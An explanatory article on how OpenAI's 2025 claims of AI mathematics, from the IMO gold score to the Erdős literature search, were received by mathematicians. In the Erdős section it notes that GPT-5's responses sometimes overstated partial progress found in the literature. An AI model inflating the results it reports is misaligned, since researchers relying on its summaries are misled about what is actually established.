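# OpenAI's claims of research-level mathematics by GPT-5, and how mathematicians received them

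## July 2025: the Olympiad gold-medal score

Between July and November 2025, OpenAI and several of its researchers published claims about what their AI models could do in mathematics. The first claim was about a score in a competition for school students. Within weeks they moved on to research, with a step-size bound from GPT-5 Pro. Mathematicians took some claims seriously and objected to others, and OpenAI's researchers withdrew one.

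The models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually do this training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Longer chains use more computation and tend to give better answers on hard problems. Researchers call the computation used to produce an answer test-time compute.

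Contest problems have known solutions that need only school mathematics, and a gifted student can find one in an hour or two. In research-level mathematics, the mathematician does not have the answer, the statement may be false, and the tools to prove it may not exist yet. There is also no answer key, so proofs are hard to check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI conceded that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

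An announcement of new mathematics by an AI system therefore needs checking for correctness, novelty, difficulty and human help. To check correctness, either an expert reads every step or someone writes a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, that a computer can check. Checking novelty requires a literature search, since the same result may appear in an old paper under different wording, and the model may have been trained on that paper. A correct and new theorem may still be easy, one that a specialist would have proved in an afternoon if they had tried. People may also have picked a promising problem, given hints, discarded failed attempts or repaired errors, all of which affect how much credit the model deserves. Nobody claims novelty for an Olympiad solution, since the setters already have their own, so the arguments of July 2025 were about correctness, difficulty and human help.

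### The announcement

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Each country sends up to six pre-university students, who write full proofs for three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 7 points. About 8% of contestants usually win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), writing for Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In 2025 the cutoff for gold was 35 points out of 42, and 67 of 630 students reached it, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

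On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental reasoning model had scored 35 points, with complete solutions to problems 1 to 5. Wei said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or outside help, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025).

OpenAI had not entered the competition, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) pointed out, so the marks were not official. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei explained that the company had hired outside graders who were former IMO medallists. Three of them graded each proof and reached a unanimous verdict. A verdict from graders paid by the company is weaker evidence than one from an Olympiad jury,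 but the team also posted the proofs publicly online. Wei called their style "a little atrocious", and his colleague Noam Brown said the team had considered using ChatGPT to tidy the prose, then decided to post the originals.

The model scored zero on problem 6. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said they had used a lot of computation on it and got back "No answer". The team still saw this as progress, because mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models, when stuck, produced convincing but wrong proofs, and that finding the error, such as a single flipped inequality, took careful work.

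This model was not GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following month. Wei said this in the announcement and added that the company would release nothing with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Independent results from *MathArena*, a benchmark that runs models on newly released competitions, are consistent with his statement. The benchmark placed GPT-5 among the best of more than 50 models, but *MathArena* (2025) reports that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 Olympiad. The gold-medal score is therefore poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

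### Why the team cared more about the method

Reinforcement learning works most easily where a program can check the answer. In the AIME, an American contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can set the reward by comparing the model's answer with the key. An Olympiad proof runs to pages and takes an expert to grade. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system got around this by writing formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI's team used no formal prover. Wei and Brown said they had found a way to make reinforcement learning work on answers that are hard to verify. They considered this the larger achievement, since most of the world's problems are not in a form that Lean can check.

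OpenAI's researchers also stressed that little of the work was specific to the Olympiad. Brown and Wei had both worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. Those projects took years and produced systems that were good at one thing. They told Sequoia Capital that the ideas for the Olympiad work had come together over about six months, with a final two-month push by a core team of three. The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, spoke of "very little IMO-specific work".

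The claim of generality may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it in July 2025 because the company had released neither a paper nor the model. In a post quoted in Jiang's (2025) discussion thread, *openai claiming gold medal results*, Brown wrote that the preparation had included collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data for training. Brown also confirmed that the system scaled up parallel computation, with what he called a multi-agent component, but would not go into the techniques.

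The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Brown cited 2021 forecasts by Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both researchers on AI risk, who had put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at 8% and 16%, respectively. Wei had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 models would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of much easier problems, and he had thought other forecasters too optimistic. About two months before the contest, a colleague at OpenAI told Brown that he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the model.

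### How good were the proofs?

There was little dispute about the proofs' correctness. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who works on optimization, thought the five proofs seemed correct and added that problem 6 was the one that needed creativity. In the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, readers who went through some of the solutions also found them complete, though oddly worded.

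Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The five problems that the model solved are rated between 5 and 25. Problem 6 is rated 50, a score he has given only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the exam happened to be a poor test because five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, the sixth was far beyond any of them, and none fell in between. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before.

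Problem 3, the hardest of the five, illustrates Epoch AI's point. The task is to find how large f(n) can be relative to n, where f is a function on the positive integers such that f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). The natural first move, setting a and b both equal to n, shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next shows that either f(n) = n throughout or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the latter case, suppose an odd prime r divided f(n). Setting a = n and b = r would then require r to divide rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) is a power of 2. A little more work shows that f(n) ≤ 4n, and an example reaches this bound. Each step follows from trying the obvious substitution, and OpenAI's model took essentially this route.

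That approach does not work on Problem 6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No language model found that number, let alone a proof that nothing smaller works.

Epoch AI saw a real gain in reliability. The experimental systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The best public model that *MathArena* had tested by then, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 of 42 points, even with a procedure that generated 32 attempts and kept the best. The score of the experimental systems seems to have been good evidence that a language model could write careful proofs of moderate difficulty, but weak evidence of anything beyond that.

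### Test conditions and official grading

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, a former IMO gold medallist, illustrated the general problem of human help by asking readers to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions into a more convenient form, or lets all six work together and hands in only their best solution. The leader might also quietly withdraw the team if no solution is good enough. The students would still solve the problems themselves, but a team that might not always reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between them and the contestants, when the teams behind the systems choose their own test conditions. He declined to comment on any self-reported score whose method the company had not disclosed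 in advance, and said that this was not aimed at one result.

OpenAI's model had the same time limit as the students and no tools, which ruled out some of Tao's variations. But OpenAI had not said how many attempts ran in parallel or how the system chose among them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* made the same complaint about "best-of-n" strategies, in which a model writes many solutions and submits the one it grades highest. Such a strategy makes comparison with a lone student unfair, but should not matter to a mathematician who only wants a proof.

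Google DeepMind did enter officially, with an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think that solved the same five problems for the same 35 points. IMO coordinators graded the proofs, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and praised the solutions as clear and precise. Luong and Lockhart disclosed that the model had a curated collection of good solutions to draw on, plus general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Official marking establishes whether the proofs are correct, but it doesn't answer Tao's question. Dolinar told reporters that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one volunteer grader also objected to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few individual coordinators is not the same as marking through channels that all the officials endorse.

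### The dispute over timing

The IMO had asked the AI companies that cooperated with it to hold their results until 28 July, so that attention would stay on the students. OpenAI published on 19 July, the weekend of the closing ceremony. Brown said that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO about an entry, but that he had spoken to one organiser before posting. He said the organiser asked him to wait until the ceremony was over, and that OpenAI did. An IMO coordinator told Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, that the announcement came before the ceremony had ended, and called it "rude and inappropriate". *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports both accounts.

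The accounts contradict each other on the hour but are compatible on the longer wait, because OpenAI had never joined the group that agreed to it. Brown said that the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to offer OpenAI a place in a Lean version of the contest, that OpenAI had declined, and that nobody had proposed an option in ordinary language. Google DeepMind, which had been waiting, got permission to publish on Monday 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said pointedly that his company had respected the board's original request.

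### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, a score of 35 was no longer remarkable. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, scoring 42 points. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said that it received the problems after the students' exam, that its model solved them within a time limit and without human intervention, and that the company sent the solutions to the IMO for grading.

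OpenAI's model had worked without tools in 2025, but RedNote ran a branch of its model inside a scaffold, software that called the model repeatedly to write proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) bases its account of the scaffold on the developer's own description.

Public models had caught up too. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents of computation. The gold cutoff that year was 29.

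### From contest to research

OpenAI's team did not present the 2025 score as research. Wei estimated that an Olympiad problem takes a brilliant student about 1.5 hours, while a research result takes the same person, as an adult, about 1,500 hours, a gap he called "very intimidating". The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a post that Willison (2025) republished, made a similar comparison and listed obstacles that extra running time alone might not remove, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Brown added that models still struggled to come up with interesting questions, though he saw no fundamental barrier to their doing so.

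Brown also had an informal test, a problem from a Stanford mathematics professor who had written to him about a year earlier proposing that they work together on hard problems. After each new reasoning model, the professor asked whether it could solve the problem. Brown ran the model and sent back the output, which he could not judge himself, and each time the professor replied that it was wrong. The experimental reasoning model also failed, but this time the output was an admission that it had no solution.

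## August and September 2025: a step-size bound and a lemma in quantum complexity

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 that uses the most computation per answer, could prove "new interesting mathematics". His example was a bound in convex optimization whose proof was short enough for any specialist to check. A month later Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, credited GPT-5 with a key step in one of his own proofs.

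### The step-size problem

Gradient descent is the most basic method for finding the lowest point of a function f. It starts somewhere and repeatedly steps downhill:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest. The method moves in the opposite direction, and the step size η sets how far. The standard theory covers functions that are convex and L-smooth. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, which means that every local minimum is a global minimum. It is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, that is, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. For such functions, any step size below 2/L makes the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on fall steadily towards the minimum.

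*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) asks for which η the falling values form a convex curve when they are plotted against the number of steps and joined by straight lines. The curve is convex if no step lowers the function by more than the step before. The question has some practical interest because, if the curve can flatten out and then drop sharply, a user may stop at the flat part and miss most of the improvement.

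The function f(x) = Lx²/2 has gradient Lx. With step size η = 1.5/L, each step replaces x by x − 1.5x = −0.5x, so the method jumps across the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. Each step therefore cuts f to a quarter of its previous value. If f starts at 1, it falls to 0.25 and then 0.0625. The drops, 0.75 and 0.1875, get smaller, so the curve of these values is convex.

For some functions a large step size breaks the pattern. With L = 1, let f be x²/2 up to x = 1 and the straight line x − 1/2 beyond it. From x = −1.8 with η = 1.9, the first step overshoots the minimum to x = 1.62, on the straight part, and lowers f by only 0.5, from 1.62 to 1.12. The second step lands at x = −0.28, close to the minimum, and lowers f by 1.08. Barzilai and colleagues used this function to show that the curve can fail to be convex for every η between 1.75/L and 2/L.

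The first version of their paper proved that the curve is always convex for η up to 1/L, which left the range from 1/L to 1.75/L open. The second version extended the result to 1.75/L, the best possible bound.

### GPT-5 Pro's proof

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version as a PDF and asked it to improve the step-size condition in the main theorem without adding hypotheses. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model returned a proof that the curve is convex for η up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

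To follow it, write gₖ for the gradient at xₖ, Δₖ = gₖ₊₁ − gₖ for the change in gradient over one step, and Dₖ = f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁) for the drop in value. The aim is to show that Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ is never negative. A standard inequality for convex L-smooth functions bounds the first drop from below:

Dₖ ≥ η⟨gₖ₊₁, gₖ⟩ + (1/(2L))‖Δₖ‖²

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. Convexity alone bounds the next drop from above:

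Dₖ₊₁ ≤ η‖gₖ₊₁‖²

Subtracting the second line from the first, and writing gₖ₊₁ as gₖ + Δₖ, gives

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ −η⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖²

The remaining inner product looks awkward, but −ηgₖ is exactly the step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁. Another standard fact, called cocoercivity, relates a step to the change in gradient along it, and here it makes −η⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ at least (1/L)‖Δₖ‖². So

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖²

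The right-hand side is non-negative whenever η ≤ 3/(2L), which is the claim.

GPT-5 Pro's proof uses only textbook inequalities. The human proof of 1.75/L uses the same kind of inequalities, but it keeps a term in ‖Δₖ₊₁‖² that GPT-5 Pro discards when bounding the second drop, and it compares xₖ directly with xₖ₊₂. Barzilai and colleagues then add three inequalities with weights 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, chosen so that the unwanted terms combine into a square. Finding those weights is the clever part, and GPT-5 Pro's proof has no comparable step.

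### New mathematics or a rediscovery?

Bubeck's announcement presented the bound as new, but in the same thread he acknowledged that the second version of the paper already contained the better bound of 1.75/L. The field therefore did not need GPT-5 Pro's result, which improved only on a superseded draft.

Bubeck gives a later, more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies that OpenAI published in November. In a chapter on the independent rediscovery of known results, he calls the experiment a "warm-up" meant to test whether GPT-5 could get from the first version to the second. By that measure, GPT-5 got about halfway.

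There is fairly good evidence that the rediscovery was independent. Bubeck inspected the reasoning traces and found no web search, and a model that had found the second version would presumably have answered 1.75/L. The model's proof is also closer to the first version's than to the second's. Bubeck says this was the first paper he tried, which addresses the concern that he had left out earlier failures. But people had posed the question, and the PDF gave the model a proof to improve and an upper limit to aim for.

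Ernest Ryu, the optimization researcher who had also assessed the Olympiad proofs, judged that an experienced PhD student could have done the work in a few hours. He was impressed that GPT-5 Pro had done it with so little human input, but did not think it was beyond what experts could do. In November, Bubeck gave a slightly longer estimate of hours for some experts and days for most. He added that OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for a few hours, had since derived 1.75/L without seeing the paper. He gave no proof or transcript of this, and the answer had by then been public for months.

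### Ryu's own experiment

In October Ryu tried GPT-5 Pro on an open problem in his field. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov had published an accelerated version of gradient descent that carries momentum from one step to the next. After k steps, its error in the function value is of order 1/k², compared with 1/k for ordinary gradient descent. But a function may reach its minimum at many points, and nobody had proved that the method's successive points settle on one of them rather than drifting among them.

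Ryu worked on a continuous-time version, in which the points become a smooth path X(t) that obeys

Ẍ + (3/t)Ẋ + ∇f(X) = 0

Mathematicians had already proved convergence with any constant above 3 in place of the 3. Their method relied on showing that certain integrals are finite, and it failed at 3 itself, the case that corresponds to Nesterov's algorithm. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, avoided the integrals. For each minimizer z, a known energy function

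E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − min f) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖²

never increases, and so it tends to a limit. Suppose the path keeps returning close to two different minimizers, a and b. In the difference E_a − E_b everything complicated cancels, leaving a simple linear equation for ‖X − a‖² − ‖X − b‖². Solving it shows that this quantity also tends to a limit. But it is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the path is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever it is near b. Both can be the limit only if a = b.

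The exchange took about twelve hours over three days, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025). Jang and Ryu estimate that roughly 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong. They filtered these out, kept a list of what was established and decided which ideas to pursue. They say that ChatGPT ultimately produced the final argument, whereas OpenAI's article says that the model suggested several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof.

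Jang and Ryu call the proof simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several other researchers had looked for one and missed the subtraction. Extending the proof to Nesterov's actual algorithm was easier, and Jang and Ryu think they could have done that unaided in a day or two. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025), in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, independently made the same extension within days of Ryu's first post, and in a more general setting. They too described the continuous-time proof as "surprisingly simple". Working in continuous time first was Ryu's idea and seems to have been essential, since GPT-5 and its successors failed when asked to prove the result for the algorithm directly.

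After the announcement, James R. Lee found a single prompt that got GPT-5 Pro to prove the continuous-time theorem. The prompt said that the theorem was true and suggested looking at pairs of possible limit points, which is where the successful argument begins. Jang and Ryu got what they judged a correct proof on their third try.

The output that Jang and Ryu printed contains the right central idea but has a gap. It assumes a lower bound on a quantity that includes a subtracted integral, which might grow without limit. It then concludes that the integral of t‖Ẋ‖² is finite. This is one of the estimates that Jang and Ryu say existing techniques cannot prove, and they suspect it may be false. Substituting the ending of their own proof, which does not need the estimate, would repair the argument.

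An early version of their paper also claimed partial results for constants from 1 up to 3. The claim relied on an AI-generated argument that they had checked less carefully because it was not for the main theorem. They later found an error that invalidated all of these results, withdrew the claim and described the episode as a cautionary tale.

### Aaronson's problem

Aaronson's paper with Freek Witteveen, of the Dutch research institute CWI, is about QMA (Quantum Merlin Arthur), a class of yes-or-no problems in which a prover, Merlin, can send a quantum state as evidence that the answer is yes. Arthur, who has a quantum computer but limited time, tests the state and accepts or rejects it. Completeness is the probability that Arthur accepts good evidence when the answer is yes. Soundness is the highest probability with which Merlin can fool Arthur when the answer is no. The usual definition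 sets completeness at 2/3 and soundness at 1/3.

Researchers have long asked whether completeness can always be raised to exactly 1, and the question remains open. In June 2025 Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen showed how to raise it to within about 1/exp(exp(n)) of 1 for a problem of size n. Their method is black-box, meaning that it runs Arthur's test without using anything about how the test works. Aaronson asked Witteveen whether a black-box method could get closer, say to within 1/exp(exp(exp(n))). Aaronson and Witteveen (2025) proved in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* that it could not.

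Aaronson and Witteveen considered a test in which Arthur can apply a rotation by an unknown angle θ and must decide whether θ lies in a "yes" range or a "no" range. For each θ, a matrix E(θ) describes Arthur's whole procedure. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, and the largest, λ₁, is the probability that Arthur accepts the best state Merlin could send. Completeness within δ of 1 means that λ₁ ≥ 1 − δ throughout the yes range, and soundness means that λ₁ ≤ 1/3 throughout the no range. They had to show that λ₁ cannot stay extremely close to 1 throughout the yes range and still fall to 1/3 or below in the no range.

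The entries of E(θ) are low-degree polynomials in the sine and cosine of θ, because Arthur has time for only a limited number of rotations. If λ₁ were also such a polynomial, classical theorems would settle the matter, since a low-degree polynomial cannot stay nearly constant over one interval and then change a great deal. But the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is not a polynomial in its entries. The proof therefore required a better-behaved function that would still reveal how close λ₁ was to 1.

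### The exchange with GPT-5

Aaronson asked GPT-5-Thinking, the mode of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. As Aaronson (2025) recounts in *The QMA Singularity*, a post on his blog, it took five minutes to produce a confident answer that he could tell was wrong. He later published his prompts. The early answers gave limits that did not depend on the size of the matrix, and he objected that this contradicted Jeffery and Witteveen's protocol, which works by making the matrix large. When the model cited theorems about rational functions (ratios of polynomials), he pointed out that the largest eigenvalue is not one. Only after that objection, in his eighth question, did it suggest a function that worked:

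Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

The left side is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of an inverse matrix. The exchange took less than half an hour.

The sum reacts violently when any eigenvalue approaches 1. In the yes range the first term alone is at least 1/δ. In the no range every eigenvalue is at most 1/3, so each term is at most 3/2, and for an N × N matrix the sum is at most 3N/2. The left side, meanwhile, is a rational function, because the usual formula for an inverse matrix involves only sums, products and one division. Its degree d is at most proportional to N times the number t of rotations. A 1969 theorem by A. A. Gončar says that a rational function of degree d cannot be more than e^(Cd) times larger across one range than across the other, where C is a constant that depends only on the ranges. Hence

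1/δ ≤ (3N/2)·e^(Cd)

The size N is exponential in the number of quantum bits Merlin sends, so e^(Cd) is doubly exponential. The gap δ can therefore be doubly exponentially small but no smaller, which matches what Jeffery and Witteveen had achieved.

### "Should have" been obvious

Aaronson wrote that he would have called a student clever for the suggestion. Several readers were less impressed. Sam Hopkins pointed out that the function is a simple case of the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool for studying the eigenvalues of random matrices, and thought it extremely likely that the training data contained variants of the idea. Sasho Nikolov recognised it as the barrier function that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used for nearly the same purpose, to control how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix gets to a limit. Tarun Kathuria argued that the approach is so dominant in random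 matrix theory that failing to try it first would count against the model.

In an update on 29 September, Aaronson agreed that the function "should have" been obvious, and would have been if he and Witteveen had known more or asked an expert. But he thought an AI that supplies such insights is "a really huge freaking deal", because it speeds up discovery itself rather than the write-up. He guessed that they would have needed a week or two to solve the problem on their own.

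The two sides were largely answering different questions. The sceptics had the better case about where the trick came from, which matters a great deal for judging whether GPT-5 can invent mathematics. The trick's origin mattered little to Aaronson, who had never claimed the function was new and had himself said that GPT-5 might have seen something similar in training. How much time GPT-5 saved depends on who else he could have asked. One reader suggested that a conversation over coffee with a colleague in spectral theory might have produced the same lemma.

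### A better function

Another reader, Phillip Harris, asked whether the determinant, det(I − E(θ)), would do just as well. It is the product of the factors 1 − λᵢ, where GPT-5's function is the sum of their reciprocals. Call it p(θ). The argument becomes:

- In the yes range, one factor is at most δ and the others are at most 1, so p ≤ δ.
- In the no range, every factor is at least 2/3, so p ≥ (2/3)ᴺ.
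- p is a polynomial in sin θ and cos θ whose degree d is at most proportional to Nt. If such a polynomial stays below δ across one range, it cannot exceed δ·e^(Cd) anywhere.
- Hence (2/3)ᴺ ≤ δ·e^(Cd), and δ is again at most doubly exponentially small.

Thomas Ahle objected that the trace is much more sensitive than the determinant to eigenvalues near 1. That is true, since a product of many moderate factors can be tiny even when no eigenvalue is close to 1. But the resulting loss is a factor of (2/3)ᴺ, which is no worse than the doubly exponential bound the proof would give anyway.

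The determinant needs no division, so Aaronson and Witteveen could replace Gončar's theorem with a simpler fact about polynomials. The determinant also offered a way to settle a question they had left open, whether the no case could be a single angle instead of a range. The limit on a polynomial's growth holds at every point, whereas a rational function can drop to zero at one point, which makes a comparison with that point useless.

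Aaronson invited Harris to become a co-author. Harris accepted, and asked whether this meant that GPT-5 would have been one too. In the revised paper, Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen use the determinant in place of GPT-5's function, as they state in a note on the use of AI. A reader asked Aaronson whether he and Witteveen would have found the determinant themselves had they kept thinking. Aaronson replied that he didn't know, and that they might have found it eventually or settled for something much less elegant than GPT-5's suggestion.

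## October 2025: the withdrawn claim about ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, mathematicians used GPT-5 to search for papers that already answered questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. The search found such papers, but an OpenAI vice president wrongly announced the published answers as new solutions to unsolved problems.

Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his problems through them, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started the Erdős Problems website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of the problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open", which meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney, now a mathematician at Columbia University,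 spent time on one such problem as a graduate student before he discovered that a 1976 paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", had solved it.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

One evening in October, Sawhney came across problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. It concerns additive bases, which are sets of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members. The squares are an example with r = 4. The problem is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it returned a reference to a solution on the first query.

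Around 12 October Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to Howlett's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026), Sawhney meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Sellke then reported that they had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, passed this on as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", adding that GPT-5 had made progress on eleven others and that all had "been open for decades". eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes all three posts.

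Sellke and Weil both wrote "found", which can mean "located" or "devised". Sellke's sentence was true because a problem listed as open may have a solution that the site's owner has missed. Weil replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved". Since a previously unsolved problem has no solution to locate, his sentence could only mean that GPT-5 had devised the solutions itself, which was false. He likewise described partial progress that GPT-5 had found in the literature on the other eleven problems as progress that it had made.

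Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote, "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

Bubeck had also posted about the ten problems and deleted the post. He later said that his excitement was about how GPT-5 helps researchers navigate existing knowledge, and that the remark about problem 339 was "tongue-in-cheek". Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe that people had simply misunderstood Bubeck. The earlier post shows that Bubeck knew the difference between finding a proof and inventing one, and The Decoder pointed out that this makes his later ambiguity harder to excuse.

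### How the search worked

Sawhney and Sellke described their method in the November paper by Bubeck and colleagues. For every problem marked open, they gave GPT-5 a link to the page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They used the ordinary ChatGPT interface and tools that ran many queries in parallel, used GPT-5 to filter the responses, and then checked the references by hand. They found no invented references, though GPT-5's responses sometimes overstated partial progress.

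The ten solved problems were numbers 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (its second part), 903, 1043 and 1079. The paper lists partial results for ten others. The October posts included an eleventh case of "progress", problem 1041, where the improvement was a corrected misprint in the problem's statement. The paper also describes a new result on problem 848, to which GPT-5 contributed an idea.

The answers were hard to find even when the source of a question was known. Problem 339 appeared in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the solution. Problem 1043 concerns whether a certain region of the plane, defined by a polynomial, must have a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke had answered no in a 1961 paper, but he did so in a brief comment between two theorems, and the paper's published review did not mention it. Most of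 the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

### Did GPT-5 only copy the answers?

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Problems 515 and 750 are good tests of that description.

Problem 515 is about entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative everywhere. If f is entire but not a polynomial, is there always a path γ running off to infinity along which the integral

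∫ |f(z)|^(−λ) |dz|

is finite for every λ > 0? For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis works, because the integrand there is e^(−λx). The problem asks whether every such f has a suitable path.

The answer is in a 1984 paper by Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman, which mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. They studied integrals of e^(−F), where F is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. If F = λ log|f|, then F is subharmonic and e^(−F) equals |f|^(−λ), so their theorem gives the path. Some definitions of "subharmonic" exclude functions that fall to minus infinity, as log|f| does wherever f is zero, but GPT-5 pointed to the passages showing that the paper's definition allows them.

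A search for the wording of problem 515 would probably have missed this paper. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27, so the connection was already in print and may have been in the training data.

For problem 750, GPT-5 supplied a step itself. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours that can be given to its points so that no two joined points match. An independent set is a set of points with no two joined. Erdős asked whether, for any fixed ε > 0, some graph of infinite chromatic number has an independent set of at least (½ − ε)m points among any m of its points. (The problem on Bloom's site asks for more, so this counts as a partial result.)

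Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi had proved something slightly different in 1982. In their graph, any m points include at least (1 − ε)m that form a bipartite graph, meaning they split into two groups with no connections inside either group. GPT-5 supplied the remaining step, which is that each group is an independent set and the larger one has at least half of these points. That gives an independent set of at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is more than Erdős asked for. The deduction is easy, but it was not in the paper GPT-5 cited, and nobody had prompted the model for it.

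Olson was right that the substantial mathematics was old. But OpenAI's staff, rather than GPT-5, presented it as the model's own work. GPT-5's output consisted of references to the people who had done the mathematics. The word "scraped" also leaves out the work of recognising a theorem in different vocabulary, which made the search useful. Bloom himself called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough". According to Howlett, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column by February 2026, mostly through literature search.

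### A proof without its source

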